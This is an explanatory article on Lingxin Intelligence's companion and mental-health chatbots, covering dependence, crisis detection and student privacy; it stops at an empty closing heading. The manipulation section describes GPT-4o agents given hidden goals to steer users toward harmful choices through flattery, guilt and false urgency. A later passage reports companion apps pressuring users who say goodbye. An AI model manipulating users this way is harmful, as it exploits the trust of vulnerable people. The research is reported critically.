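# Lingxin Intelligence and the ethics of AI companions and mental-health chatbots

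## Lingxin Intelligence, its products and the concerns they raise

Lingxin Intelligence (聆心智能, sometimes written Ling Xin in English; in full, Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology Co., Ltd.) is a Beijing company that makes chatbots for emotional conversation. Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, founded it in late 2021. Its products include a mental-health chatbot named Emohaa, a language model that plays human-like characters, an app where people talk to such characters, and a soundproofed cabin where students talk to an AI counsellor.

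These products are, to varying degrees, companion chatbots, which are AI programs meant for ongoing emotional conversation rather than for completing tasks. Most of the ethical debate is about companion chatbots as a class. Supporters say they offer cheap, private help in a country with too few mental-health professionals. Critics worry about people who come to rely on a machine for comfort, and about what happens when one of them is suicidal.

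### From the Emotional Chatting Machine to language models

Huang leads Tsinghua's Conversational AI (CoAI) group, from which Lingxin grew. The group first drew international press coverage in 2017 with a program called the Emotional Chatting Machine. According to *How can artificial intelligence manage emotional conversations?*, an undated Tsinghua University research feature, the program was trained on 23,000 sentences from Weibo, the Chinese blogging service. People had labelled each sentence by hand with an emotion, such as anger, disgust, happiness or sadness. From enough labelled examples, a program can learn which words go with which emotion.

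Huang and four colleagues described the design in a 2018 conference paper. The program received a target emotion for its reply. As it built the sentence, it tracked how much of that emotion remained to be expressed and chose between ordinary and emotional words at each step. This procedure makes a reply sad through its wording and does not require the program to feel anything.

Today's companion chatbots run on language models, programs that take in text and compute how likely each possible next word is. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. To produce a reply, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and repeats. Further training on selected conversations makes certain kinds of reply more likely, such as short factual answers for a search tool or warm ones for a companion.

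The CoAI group has built both task assistants and emotional chatbots. Its chatbot Tao Ma handles self-service orders, logistics and library management, where a conversation has a clear end and a result that is either right or wrong. Emotional conversation often has no definable goal and can go in any direction, so the group finds it hard to build for. Huang told Tsinghua University that such a system needs shared background knowledge, empathy that suits the user's culture, and even humour. One of the group's models extracts personal details during a chat, such as interests and stage of life, to help the chatbot keep a consistent persona. Huang described the goal as "a more interactive and intimate experience".

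This also makes success hard to measure. A user who returns to an emotional chatbot ten times may be getting better or may be unable to stop, whereas having to return to Tao Ma ten times over one order is plainly bad service.

### Who owns Lingxin

Huang and another Tsinghua researcher set up Lingxin to bring the group's chatbots to market. Preqin's *Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology*, an entry in a commercial database, puts the staff at about 30, mainly in research and development. The entry also mentions a side project, an in-car assistant for the electric-vehicle brand Beyonca.

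Zhipu AI, a large language model developer founded by Tsinghua alumni in 2019, invested in Lingxin's angel round in 2021 and in a second early round in 2023. In August 2023 Lingxin began invitation-only tests of Echo, a language model that it had developed with the CoAI group and described as a source of empathy and companionship. On 22 September, the Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported that Zhipu had bought the whole company. TechNode, which relayed the report in English, cited an industry insider who put Lingxin's valuation at hundreds of millions of yuan.

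The limited evidence on present ownership points the same way. EMIS's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Ltd*, a commercial company profile updated in March 2026, lists Lingxin as a wholly owned subsidiary of Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's formal name. This agrees with 36Kr's report and is probably correct, but a company filing would be more reliable because the profile contains a large error. It dates Zhipu's incorporation to April 2026, months after the company's stock-market debut in Hong Kong on 8 January (China Daily, 2026).

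If the entry is correct, a listed company, Knowledge Atlas Technology, is now responsible for what happens to Lingxin's users. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* divides revenue of 724.3 million yuan among an open platform for developers, agents for businesses, general-purpose models for businesses, and technical services. The breakdown has no separate line for companion or mental-health products, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much Lingxin earns or how many people use its products.

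Who runs Lingxin from day to day is even less certain. SCAI's *Minlie Huang* (2025), a contributor profile on a Singapore government site, lists Huang as an associate professor at Tsinghua. But Huang was still speaking for Lingxin's work in December 2025, according to the AI-generated summary that the Chinese business magazine Caixin attached to its *Can AI Therapists Read Your Mind?* (2026). That summary describes Huang as the founder, which does not establish whether Huang also manages the company.

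### What the products are for

Emohaa comes closest to therapy. The CoAI group and Lingxin built it for people with anxiety, depression or insomnia, and offered it through the messaging app WeChat for a two-week trial. One part leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that teaches people to notice and question their negative thoughts. The other part is open conversation, where isolated people can vent. Tsinghua presents Emohaa as a supplement to existing mental-health services, and Huang thinks such chatbots should operate under human supervision at this stage.

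CharacterGLM and AiU are closer to entertainment. Lingxin and Zhipu released CharacterGLM in 2023 as a language model for playing human-like characters, and other products build on it. One is AiU, Lingxin's own app, in which users create AI characters and talk with them. (Preqin lists an "AI Utopia" platform, which is probably the same product.) AiU's purpose is not entirely clear, though. In *Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology Co., Ltd*, a brief web profile and not a strong source, Endicott describes it as a companion app that aims to provide emotional support.

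The AI Space Station is Lingxin's cabin for schools and universities. Students sit inside and talk to an AI counsellor. Lingxin offers the product as a mixture of support and monitoring, with alerts when a student seems to be in crisis. The institution chooses it for its students, whereas anyone who dislikes AiU can delete it.

Consumer AI companies in China tend to avoid the words "psychological counselling" and describe their products as companions for mild distress, according to Caixin's summary. Products of this sort fall outside the rules for medical devices. By contrast, Wonder Lab's WL-iCBT was certified in December 2025 as a digital treatment for depression, in China's highest class of medical device, and psychiatrists prescribe it. A companion app needs no prescription, so someone who is seriously depressed can easily open one and may not care that it is labelled for mild distress.

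### The case for AI support

China has a shortage of mental-health professionals. Caixin's summary gives a figure of about 8.6 per 100,000 people, against 111.92 in Japan and 223.76 in Germany, and attributes it to the World Health Organization's *Mental Health Atlas* for 2020. The summary refers to "professionals" in one place and "psychotherapists" in another. The broader term is almost certainly right, because 223.76 per 100,000 would mean more than 180,000 psychotherapists in Germany, far more than it has. The Chinese figure therefore probably includes nurses and other staff, which would make the number of people who can offer talking therapy even lower.

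Few people who need treatment get it. Huxiu's *精神病院改名求生，但想吃“心理医生”这碗饭的太多了* (2026), an article on the troubles of Chinese psychiatric hospitals, reports that 9.5% of adults with depression have ever been treated, and 0.5% have been treated adequately. These figures are second-hand, but the treatment gap would be very large even if they were several times too low.

Staffing cannot be the whole explanation, however, because some people who could reach a hospital evidently prefer not to. China had 5,023 mental-health institutions by 2025, yet net profit at Kangning, the best-known private chain, fell by 7.5% in the first half of 2026. Huxiu reports that 31% of patients feel stigma about their condition, and that hospitals have begun to replace "psychiatric" in their names with "psychological rehabilitation" or "brain".

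A chatbot avoids some of this because nobody sees the user walk through the door. The same reasoning applies in schools, where a child may be unwilling to tell a parent or teacher about bullying. Yan (2026), in *孩子有心事不敢说？*, describes a counselling robot that a different company, from Jiangsu province, sells to schools. Pupils can use it at break without an appointment, and the company's chairman, Zhao Binglai, hopes it will relieve a general shortage of school counsellors. Zhao has a commercial interest in the robot, but the reluctance Zhao describes is real enough, and Lingxin's cabins are meant to overcome it too.

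AI services are also cheaper than therapy. Caixin notes that an hour with a therapist can cost hundreds or even thousands of yuan, while an AI service is free or costs tens of yuan a month. Huxiu puts a typical subscription at about 40 yuan a month, some 2% of the cost of professional counselling. This difference changes who gets any help at all. At a September 2026 forum on AI and mental health, Jian Lili, who heads a Chinese counselling platform, said that traditional counselling mostly serves educated, well-paid people in the biggest cities, while AI products are reaching delivery riders, migrant workers and people too ill to leave home (Ji, 2026, *AI对心理健康意味着什么*).

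Low prices have not produced secure businesses. This weakens the case somewhat, since closures hurt people who rely on a service because they can afford nothing else. Woebot, an American mental-health chatbot that Tsinghua's feature names as a peer of Emohaa, shut down in 2025. Kintsugi, another AI mental-health company, raised more than $30 million, spent over $16 million of it on review by the US drug regulator, and closed when the money ran out.

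People's need for help does not show that a chatbot meets it. The main evidence that Lingxin's products benefit users is the Emohaa trial, a short study with 134 participants in which users reported milder symptoms.

### What critics worry about

Four concerns come up often. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that is hard to give up or that displaces relationships with people. Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings or intentions to a machine, and designers encourage it when they give a program a name, a personality and a past. Crisis handling covers what a chatbot and its operator do when a user shows signs of being at risk of suicide or self-harm, where a mistake can lead to a death. The privacy concern is that people tell these programs things they would tell nobody else, and the operator may keep a record.

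Critics mostly direct these objections at this kind of product rather than at Lingxin by name, and the forum Ji covered was typical. Despite the praise for AI's reach, Jian argued there that language models tend to flatter, and that a user who dislikes a reply can close the window or tell the program to behave differently. A client working with a human counsellor has to live through disappointment and anger and then repair the relationship, which Jian considers much of the treatment. Wu Mengyue, a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warned that limitless empathy can strengthen a user's mistaken beliefs, and said that some of the warmest models had performed worst in safety tests.

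Two psychologists at the forum were more worried about who the users are. Katie Aafjes-van Doorn of NYU Shanghai cited surveys in which the people most inclined to use AI therapy had severe symptoms, insecure attachments and little social support. These people have the most to gain from cheap help but are also the most likely to use it to avoid other people. Li Songwei thought it dangerous to give AI directly to vulnerable teenagers as a treatment, and preferred using it to help their parents and teachers. Li was speaking about AI in general, but the concern is relevant to the AI Space Station, which puts a student alone in a room with an AI counsellor.

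China's regulators have also addressed these products as a class, through Interim Measures on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. No public scandal or regulatory action naming Lingxin is known. This is only weak evidence in its favour, because harm in a private conversation with a chatbot reaches the news only if the user or their family makes it public.

Asked whether open-ended chatbots might replace human contact, Huang told Tsinghua University that the aim was not to "make users depend on our chatbots and consider them their best friends", but to help people identify their problems and get on better with others. Huang acknowledged that it might become clear only with time how to monitor this. Emohaa's exercises fit that aim well enough, but it is much harder to see how AiU does, since its users invent a character and come back to talk to it.

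## How human-like characters can create dependence

Lingxin's app AiU gives people several reasons to come back to the characters they invent. Lingxin presented it in August 2023 together with CharacterGLM, the language model it runs on. Zheng Xiangqi (2023) reported the managers' account of both in *聆心智能发布超拟人大模型，使AI兼具“智商”与“情商”* for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. AiU was still in internal testing then, so its details may have changed.

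### Persona, memory and mood

A user begins by giving the character a persona. *CharacterGLM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper Huang co-authored with staff from Lingxin and Zhipu, lists what a persona can include: facts such as name, job, tastes, opinions and family, and habits of speech such as a dialect, a catchphrase, or a gentle or cold manner. The model receives this profile as ordinary text before the conversation and predicts replies that fit it. The developers trained it partly on conversations between pairs of hired workers, one of whom played the character. "Virtual love" was one of their four categories of character, along with celebrities, everyday figures such as classmates, and characters from games and films.

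The second step is memory. Zheng Shuliang, a co-founder of Lingxin, told Huanqiu that the system picks out information from both sides of a conversation as it happens, saves it in a private database, and draws on it in later replies. Zhou and colleagues still listed long-term memory as an unsolved problem that November, so the early characters probably forgot a lot.

Third, the model estimates the user's mood from the conversation and fits its reply to that mood.

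An invented example shows how the steps work together. A student called Xiaoyu creates a character named Chen, a patient older classmate who loves old films and always has time to talk. One evening she writes that her roommates have gone to dinner without her. Chen replies that being left out hurts, and asks what she would have ordered. She says spicy noodles, and adds that she has failed a chemistry test. A week later she writes only that she is tired. Chen asks whether it is chemistry again, and tells her to get some spicy noodles, then come back and tell it everything.

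Xiaoyu wrote Chen to be patient, so Chen never has a bad day or needs comforting in return, and Xiaoyu's roommates will look worse by comparison. The remark about chemistry makes her feel known. It also makes leaving harder, because a character on another app, or a new friend, would know nothing about her. Comfort arrives within seconds, so she learns to open the app whenever she feels low.

All of this can happen without anyone at Lingxin wanting her to become dependent. Memory and tact are ordinary improvements to a chatbot, and Chen could have used both to suggest that she knock on the roommates' door. The reply she gets depends largely on what the developers trained the model to do and what they counted as a good answer.

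### How the developers judged CharacterGLM

Zhou and colleagues had three main criteria for a successful character: human-likeness, engagement, and consistency, meaning how well the character kept to its profile. They defined engagement to include the user's "emotional connection" with the character, and wrote that engaging characters encourage a long-term connection.

The researchers recruited ten people for the main test to rate CharacterGLM and ten rival models. Each rater created two characters, talked with every model for at least 20 turns, and gave scores from 1 to 5. The largest version of CharacterGLM scored 4.33 for human-likeness and 4.23 for engagement, the highest scores on both measures. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 4.00 and 3.97. In a separate comparison, raters picked the better of two replies shown side by side. CharacterGLM roughly tied with GPT-4 overall but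 won 55% to 40% in love scenes, with the rest tied.

Another test counted faults in each reply, such as repetition or stepping out of character. The researchers added up the faults and subtracted the share of replies that actively kept the conversation going, so a model could offset some of its faults by prolonging the chat.

Raters gave CharacterGLM 4.99 out of 5 for safety, but that criterion covered whether individual replies met ethical standards. Nobody measured loneliness or dependence, and a 20-turn conversation with a recruited rater could hardly have revealed either. This was normal for a language-model paper in 2023. It matters more that the developers trained the model further on prototype replies that early users had rewritten until they were satisfied. That teaches a model to say what people want to hear in the moment, which may differ from what would help them in the longer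 term.

### Huang's reply on dependence

Huang described a different goal to Tsinghua University, saying that chatbots should help people get on better with others, not become their best friends. That conversation was mainly about Emohaa and took place before the Emohaa trial appeared in a journal in 2023, so Huang was probably speaking before the public had heard of AiU. By August 2023 Lingxin's managers were using other language. AiU's product lead told Huanqiu that users would get companionship as well as practical help, and offered a slogan: you create the AI, it exists because of you, and it stays by your side.

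The two statements do not flatly contradict each other. Emohaa is for people with symptoms, so it succeeds when a user gets better and stops using it. AiU is closer to a game or a social network, and few people would expect the company behind one of those to want its users to leave. People can also enjoy a chatbot's companionship without depending on it, as they can with a friend's.

Some tension remains despite the different purposes. Huang spoke of emotionally responsive programs in general, which include AiU. The CharacterGLM paper, on which Huang is the corresponding author, says characters need long-term memory to foster "deep and stable relationships with users". A character with that kind of relationship to a user is close to being the best friend that Huang did not want a chatbot to become. Lingxin could help address this concern by publishing figures on whether AiU's heavy users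 see more or less of other people, the test Huang's words imply.

### What happens to users

The most detailed evidence from Chinese users comes from *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 30 people in romantic or intimate relationships with AI. The researchers found participants mainly through the Chinese social platform rednote. Most were young women, and their relationships had lasted between one and 58 months. Participants used ChatGPT and Chinese apps such as Xingye and Doubao. None named AiU as a main platform, so the findings are about companion AI in general.

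Nineteen participants had considered their own emotional needs when designing their AI partner, much as Xiaoyu did. At least eight said relying on AI had made them less inclined to spend time with friends and family. One noticed that they wanted to send pictures of food and scenery to the AI before anyone else. Another said her therapist had first suggested talking to an AI and later warned her against relying on it too much. A man described a character that went quiet whenever he mentioned going out with female friends, which made him feel guilty.

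These users treated an AI partner's ability to recall shared experiences as the main sign that it was still the same partner. After a model update changed one woman's AI, she compared the experience to "mourning someone who is still physically sitting right in front of you".

Others described benefits. One woman first modelled her AI on a violent former boyfriend, then gradually reshaped it into a kinder guide, and said it taught her to stay calm at work. Another found her relationship with her human partner improved once the AI relieved some of her stress.

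Pang and colleagues explain the split by arguing that AI amplifies whatever state a user brings to it. In their view, it gives people who are trying to recover practice at trusting, and makes people who avoid others more avoidant. This explanation is plausible, but interviews cannot establish it. The study also had no comparison group and accepted only people still in a relationship with an AI. It therefore excluded anyone who had tried an AI partner, got bored and left, and such people may be very common.

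Loneliness can also come before heavy AI use. *The Real Her?* (Zhang and Li, 2025), a study based on 14 interviews about Chinese women's relationships with AI, describes a participant who began spending more time with AI after a conflict with her friends, and then stopped going out with them. A survey would show that she used AI heavily and had few friends, but not which caused the other.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an American app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start later tended to confide in it more and use it more for companionship. At the second survey, heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and people who had less of this contact reported lower well-being.

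The average effect was tiny. The researchers measured it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in the group differ from one another. An increase of one standard deviation in intensive use was associated with 0.17 of a standard deviation less in-person contact. The effect of use on well-being through reduced contact was about 0.02 of a standard deviation. A few people could still have been badly affected, even though the average was this small.

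The follow-up survey measured use, contact and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show that using the app caused people to have less contact with each other. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take part. Of the 439 people who did, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely than the others to have stayed, which counts against the simplest account of dependence.

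Experiments can provide stronger evidence because they randomly assign who uses the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers assigned people to use Replika, a popular American companion chatbot, or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what is almost certainly the same trial. It reports that there were 183 participants and that, four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

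This is good evidence against treating companion chatbots as addictive for everyone, but weaker evidence about the people critics worry about, who seek a companion because they are lonely. Returning to an app out of habit is also different from needing it for comfort.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. Participants were assigned to text or voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones made people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less dependent. If that holds for other chatbots, emotional topics may encourage dependence less than conversation with no set purpose, which is what AiU offers. People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier, more dependent and less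 sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is no better evidence about causes than a survey would be.

On this evidence, a companion app probably has little effect on most users' social lives, but it probably does more harm to a minority who are already isolated when they start and use it heavily. Nobody has published a comparable study of AiU's users.

### The manipulation experiment

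Manipulation is a separate danger because it involves covert influence for a hidden aim. Dependence can develop through honest conversations, without anyone intending to trap the user. Manipulation can also succeed in a single conversation, even if the user never opens the app again.

Huang is a senior author of an experiment on AI manipulation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recruited 233 adults through WeChat and Prolific, a British platform for finding research participants. About half considered shopping decisions about a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The rest considered emotional problems involving low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each scenario had four options, one good and three harmful. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were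 withdrawing, venting without reflection and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Each person was randomly assigned one of three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the study had six groups of 37 to 41 people. The neutral agent was instructed to help the user. The manipulative agent had a secret target: it would earn 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. The third agent had the same target and a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

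| Share of decisions that changed | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases, towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems, towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems, towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for two of the purchase figures. The detailed results, which add up to 100% for each group, give 61.4% and 28.3%.)

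Adding a list of tactics to the hidden goal made almost no difference to these decisions, because GPT-4o could find ways to pursue the goal without it. People rarely noticed the manipulation. Among those discussing emotional problems, only 8.1% mentioned any sign that the manipulative agent was trying to influence them, and 86.5% found it helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral agent.

The decisions were hypothetical, and people give up an imaginary fitness tracker more easily than a real friendship. The researchers also excluded anyone with a mental illness, so the results do not show how the people most likely to seek emotional support would respond. The experiment shows what a company could do with a hidden instruction, but it did not involve CharacterGLM or any Lingxin product and is not evidence that Lingxin has given such an instruction.

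In the paper, Sabour and colleagues, including Huang, warn about dependence more sharply than Huang did in the earlier reply to Tsinghua. They write that an AI counsellor could encourage people to withdraw from others under the guise of stress relief, while secretly trying to make them dependent or sell them a premium subscription. In this scenario, manipulation is a means of producing dependence.

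*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with emotional pressure. The characters made users feel guilty, hinted at what users would miss by leaving, or described physically holding them back. These replies increased engagement. The audit is a reason to check how AiU's characters respond to goodbyes, but it is not evidence of how they behave.

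### The case for leaving users to choose

Defenders of companion chatbots point first to the relief they bring. Zhou and colleagues argue that love and belonging are basic human needs, and that talking with a character of one's choice can help meet them. A participant in Zhang and Li's interviews valued being able to talk without worrying about how the listener would feel. That freedom can help someone under strain. Nanjing University's *NJU researcher shares opinions on emotional AI* (2026), which reprints excerpts from a newspaper interview with four Chinese academics, adds that people can use emotional AI to practise communicating before they try it with others.

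Choice also matters, since adults spend whole evenings on novels and games without anyone asking them to justify it. Ten of the 30 people Pang and colleagues interviewed also had a human partner. Several were relieved not to have to defend their attachment to the interviewers. Treating every such attachment as a symptom would be condescending and would probably make people hide it.

The same Chinese academics warn, however, that too much conversation without conflict may weaken young people's ability to handle real relationships. Experiments so far have been too short to test this, since such a change could take years. The warning matters for Lingxin because, by August 2023, the Chinese education company iHuman (洪恩) was using CharacterGLM in a question-and-answer product for children, with characters meant to provide warm conversation. Children are much less able than adults to judge what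 such a character is for.

Being free to choose a companion app also protects people less once they are attached. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed its erotic role-play, and Pang and colleagues report that users grieved as if they had lost a human partner. Those users had chosen Replika freely but had no say in the change. AiU's users are in the same position, because Lingxin can alter the model or close the app however much they have invested in a character.

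## Crisis detection and the privacy of users

For every message a user types into the open-conversation part of Emohaa, one program writes a reply and another checks the message for signs of suicidal thoughts. *A chatbot for mental health support* (Sabour, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this design and reports a trial of the chatbot.

### How Emohaa handles a message

Suppose a user writes that her manager shouted at her in front of the whole office and that she has barely slept since. A language model first chooses a support strategy drawn from the practice of human helpers, such as affirming her feelings, making a suggestion, or self-disclosure (mentioning a similar experience). It then writes a reply that fits the strategy and the conversation so far. If it chose affirmation, it might write that a public telling-off would keep most people awake.

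The developers used an English dataset of conversations between people in distress and trained supporters, which professionals translated into Chinese. The supporters' self-disclosure is a poor model for a chatbot, because a person who mentions a cruel boss has presumably had one, while Emohaa would have to make one up.

The second program is a classifier that flags messages showing signs of suicidal thoughts. When it flags one, Emohaa shows the user contact details for professional help. The published design has no step that notifies another person, so users still have to contact help themselves, at a moment when that may be very hard.

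The classifier can miss a crisis when someone avoids the obvious words, for example by writing that everybody's life would be easier without them. An earlier CoAI paper, *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, had a category called "risk ignorance" for replies that overlook this kind of danger. The classifier can also raise a false alarm, perhaps over a student who writes that an exam is killing them. Classifiers of this sort usually compute a probability, and developers choose how high it must be before the system acts. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are fine. Sabour and colleagues do not report how often Emohaa's classifier makes either error.

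Clinicians generally consider a missed crisis much worse than a false alarm. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a scoring guide that rates the potential for harm as high for a missed sign of suicide risk and low for a false alarm. That ranking suits Emohaa, where a false alarm means the user sees a phone number they do not need, better than it suits a system that alerts a teacher.

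Huang, who also wants human supervision, told Tsinghua University that the group puts "great emphasis" on analysing users' behaviour for early signs of disorders such as depression and suicidal thinking. This goes further than Emohaa's classifier because it looks for trouble before a user writes anything alarming. It is also more intrusive, and human supervision requires somebody to read at least some of what users write.

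The trial had some supervision of this kind. Staff checked participants' use every three days and analysed their open conversations, partly to see whether the chatbot was working properly. Checking every three days is much too slow to help someone in a crisis. To protect privacy, the researchers told participants not to give their names, addresses or dates of birth, and anonymised the data, which they offered to other researchers on request. These precautions help, but people who know a participant can still recognise them from a detailed account of a divorce or a row at work.

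### What the Emohaa trial found

The trial was longer and larger than Tsinghua's feature suggests. According to the journal paper, it lasted 21 days and had 247 participants, but only 134 of them provided any data afterwards.

The researchers recruited adults who were not in therapy, using online posters that colleagues and friends shared. They randomly assigned 301 people to three groups, then excluded 38 who had not completed the first questionnaires and 16 whose answers suggested a risk of suicide. This left 72 people who used only the structured exercises, 70 who used the exercises and the open conversation, and 105 on a waiting list for a mindfulness course. The exercises included step-by-step writing about feelings.

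The table shows each group's average score before and after the trial. Lower scores are better. The last column gives the probability of differences at least this large between the groups' changes if Emohaa had no effect. Researchers conventionally take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| Measure | Exercises only | Exercises and open conversation | Waiting list | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
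| Depression | 17.32 → 16.15 | 16.64 → 15.15 | 15.67 → 16.65 | 0.002 |
| Negative feelings | 23.33 → 21.07 | 22.98 → 20.81 | 21.25 → 22.89 | 0.003 |
| Insomnia | 17.22 → 15.29 | 17.05 → 16.31 | 15.53 → 15.97 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 16.72 → 14.69 | 16.34 → 14.12 | 15.83 → 14.45 | 0.556 |

The benefits were small. On a scale from 9 to 36, depression scores fell by 1 to 1.5 points in the Emohaa groups and rose by 1 point in the waiting-list group. There was no measured effect on positive feelings.

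Some of the apparent benefit may be due to chance. The waiting-list group started with better scores on all three measures on which Emohaa seemed to work. When groups differ by luck at the start, their averages tend to move closer together, which can look like improvement in one group and decline in another. By the end, the exercises-only group's depression score was just half a point below the waiting list's.

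The anxiety results are harder to interpret. *Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Sabour, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, listed anxiety among the improvements in its highlights. That version analysed only the 134 people who had provided data afterwards. The journal version still finds an improvement among those people, but none in its main analysis of all 247, and its abstract leaves anxiety out.

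The main analysis is the better guide in principle because it includes people who left, and people often give up on a treatment that is not helping them. For those who left, the researchers reused the first answers, which assumes no change. This makes the published anxiety figures hard to reconcile. The paper reports that anxiety stayed the same among people on the waiting list who finished, but fell by 1.4 points for the whole waiting list. Adding people who were assumed not to change could not produce that fall. Until someone rechecks the data, the trial is not good evidence either way on anxiety.

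Nearly half the participants dropped out, which is a problem for every result. Those who left had resembled the others at the start. But Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the missing data were random, and took the statistically significant result as confirmation that they were. In the usual form of that test, a significant result is evidence against randomness.

The trial offers even less support for open conversation, the part of Emohaa most like a companion chatbot. Adding it to the exercises made no significant difference by the end of the 21 days. Insomnia continued to improve afterwards in the group with open conversation, but only 43 people from the two Emohaa groups answered the follow-up questionnaire, which the researchers considered too few to show that open conversation was better. Of 31 users who rated it, 18 said it made them feel heard, while others complained of rigid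 or irrelevant replies. The model could process only 128 words at a time, so something worrying that a user wrote early on might have had no influence on later replies.

The paper discloses that four of its eight authors, including Huang, worked for Lingxin. Such ties are common in studies of new products, but they are a good reason to want an independent trial. On the existing evidence, the exercises probably help some people with moderate symptoms a little. The trial does not test crisis handling, because the researchers responsibly excluded the 16 people at risk of suicide and referred them to professional help.

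### How other chatbots respond to people at risk

A case that did not involve Lingxin made the danger of poor crisis handling widely known. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and his parents sued its developer, OpenAI. According to Caixin's summary, they alleged that the company had put profit before safety. Caixin also wrote that liability in such cases depends on proving a direct causal link between the AI and the death.

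Testing chatbots on people in crisis would be unethical, so researchers simulate users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used one language model to play users with 30 profiles. Each profile combined a vulnerability, such as depression or psychosis, with an aim, such as seeking help with a risky action or relying on the chatbot emotionally. The simulated users held 810 conversations with nine chatbots and tried to draw out unsafe replies. Another model scored the chatbots on 13 kinds of risk, including a poor response to self-harm.

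On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02. OpenAI's GPT-5 was second best with 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. None of the nine models was a Lingxin product, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't show how the latest versions behave.

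How risk built up probably matters more for Emohaa's design. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, and rose earlier and more sharply when the simulated user wanted to depend on the chatbot. Replies that were kind on their own could gradually reinforce a harmful belief. A classifier that checks each message for suicidal thoughts could miss this, since the problem is in the chatbot's replies and the user may never write anything that sounds suicidal.

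The automated scoring also has limits. When the researchers asked 27 clinicians to rate some of the same replies, the clinicians agreed only moderately with the automated scores and slightly less with one another. What counts as a safe reply is partly a matter of professional judgment, which a company hides when it reports a single safety score for its chatbot.

### The AI Space Station

Unlike Emohaa's published design, Lingxin's cabin for schools has crisis alerts that can bring in another person. A school can act on an alert only if someone can identify the student inside, so the monitoring, which Caixin's summary describes as anonymous, cannot be anonymous to everyone. The student may still be anonymous to classmates, or to teachers until an alert goes out.

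*已服务超5000所学校！安智科技“小智AI空间站”倾听孩子心声* (周, 2026), a news report from Changsha, describes a similar cabin in detail. The Changsha company Anzhi Technology developed this cabin with Huang's Emohaa team, and the cabin's Chinese name includes the two characters of "Lingxin". It may not be the product that Caixin describes, so Lingxin's own cabins could work differently.

In Anzhi's version, the student sits on a small sofa, closes the door and scans their face to confirm their identity. They can then talk to the AI or choose a topic such as bullying, which brings up questions like whether classmates have ever insulted them. If the AI detects a risk, it automatically sends an alert to a platform that teachers use. The project's manager said that only teachers authorised by the school, usually its psychology specialists, can see the conclusions. According to the report, parents also hear about potential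 problems, which could be dangerous for the child if a parent is the cause.

The same cabin offers an "anonymous tree hole" ("tree hole" is a Chinese expression for a place to confide secrets). A child who has just scanned their face could easily take "anonymous" to mean that nobody will find out.

The Jiangsu counselling robot that Yan describes, also sold as a tree hole, alerts staff as this cabin does. It texts the school's psychology teacher when a student raises a high-risk topic. A human counsellor would also break a confidence to protect a child in serious danger. A good counsellor explains this before the child starts talking, and a cabin could do the same on its first screen.

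Neither Caixin's summary nor the Changsha report covers how long the operator keeps conversations, whether it may use them to train its models, or whether a student can refuse. A child may find it hard to turn down something a teacher has arranged. Schools should get written answers on these points before they install a cabin, especially now that the education ministry encourages them to try AI assistants.

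According to Caixin, Huang said in December 2025 that Lingxin's system had screened 150,000 students at several schools in four days. They probably did not all sit in cabins. If each screening took ten minutes and the cabins ran for eight hours a day, Lingxin would have needed about 780 cabins. *MoE backs AI-powered 'psychological assistants'*, a briefing on Chinese education policy, lists Lingxin's AI assessment systems separately from the AI spaces it has put in hundreds of schools, so most students probably used ordinary computers or tablets. Huang's figure shows that the system is fast, but not how many students it flagged, how many of those were really at risk, or what happened to them next.

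### Missed crises and false alarms

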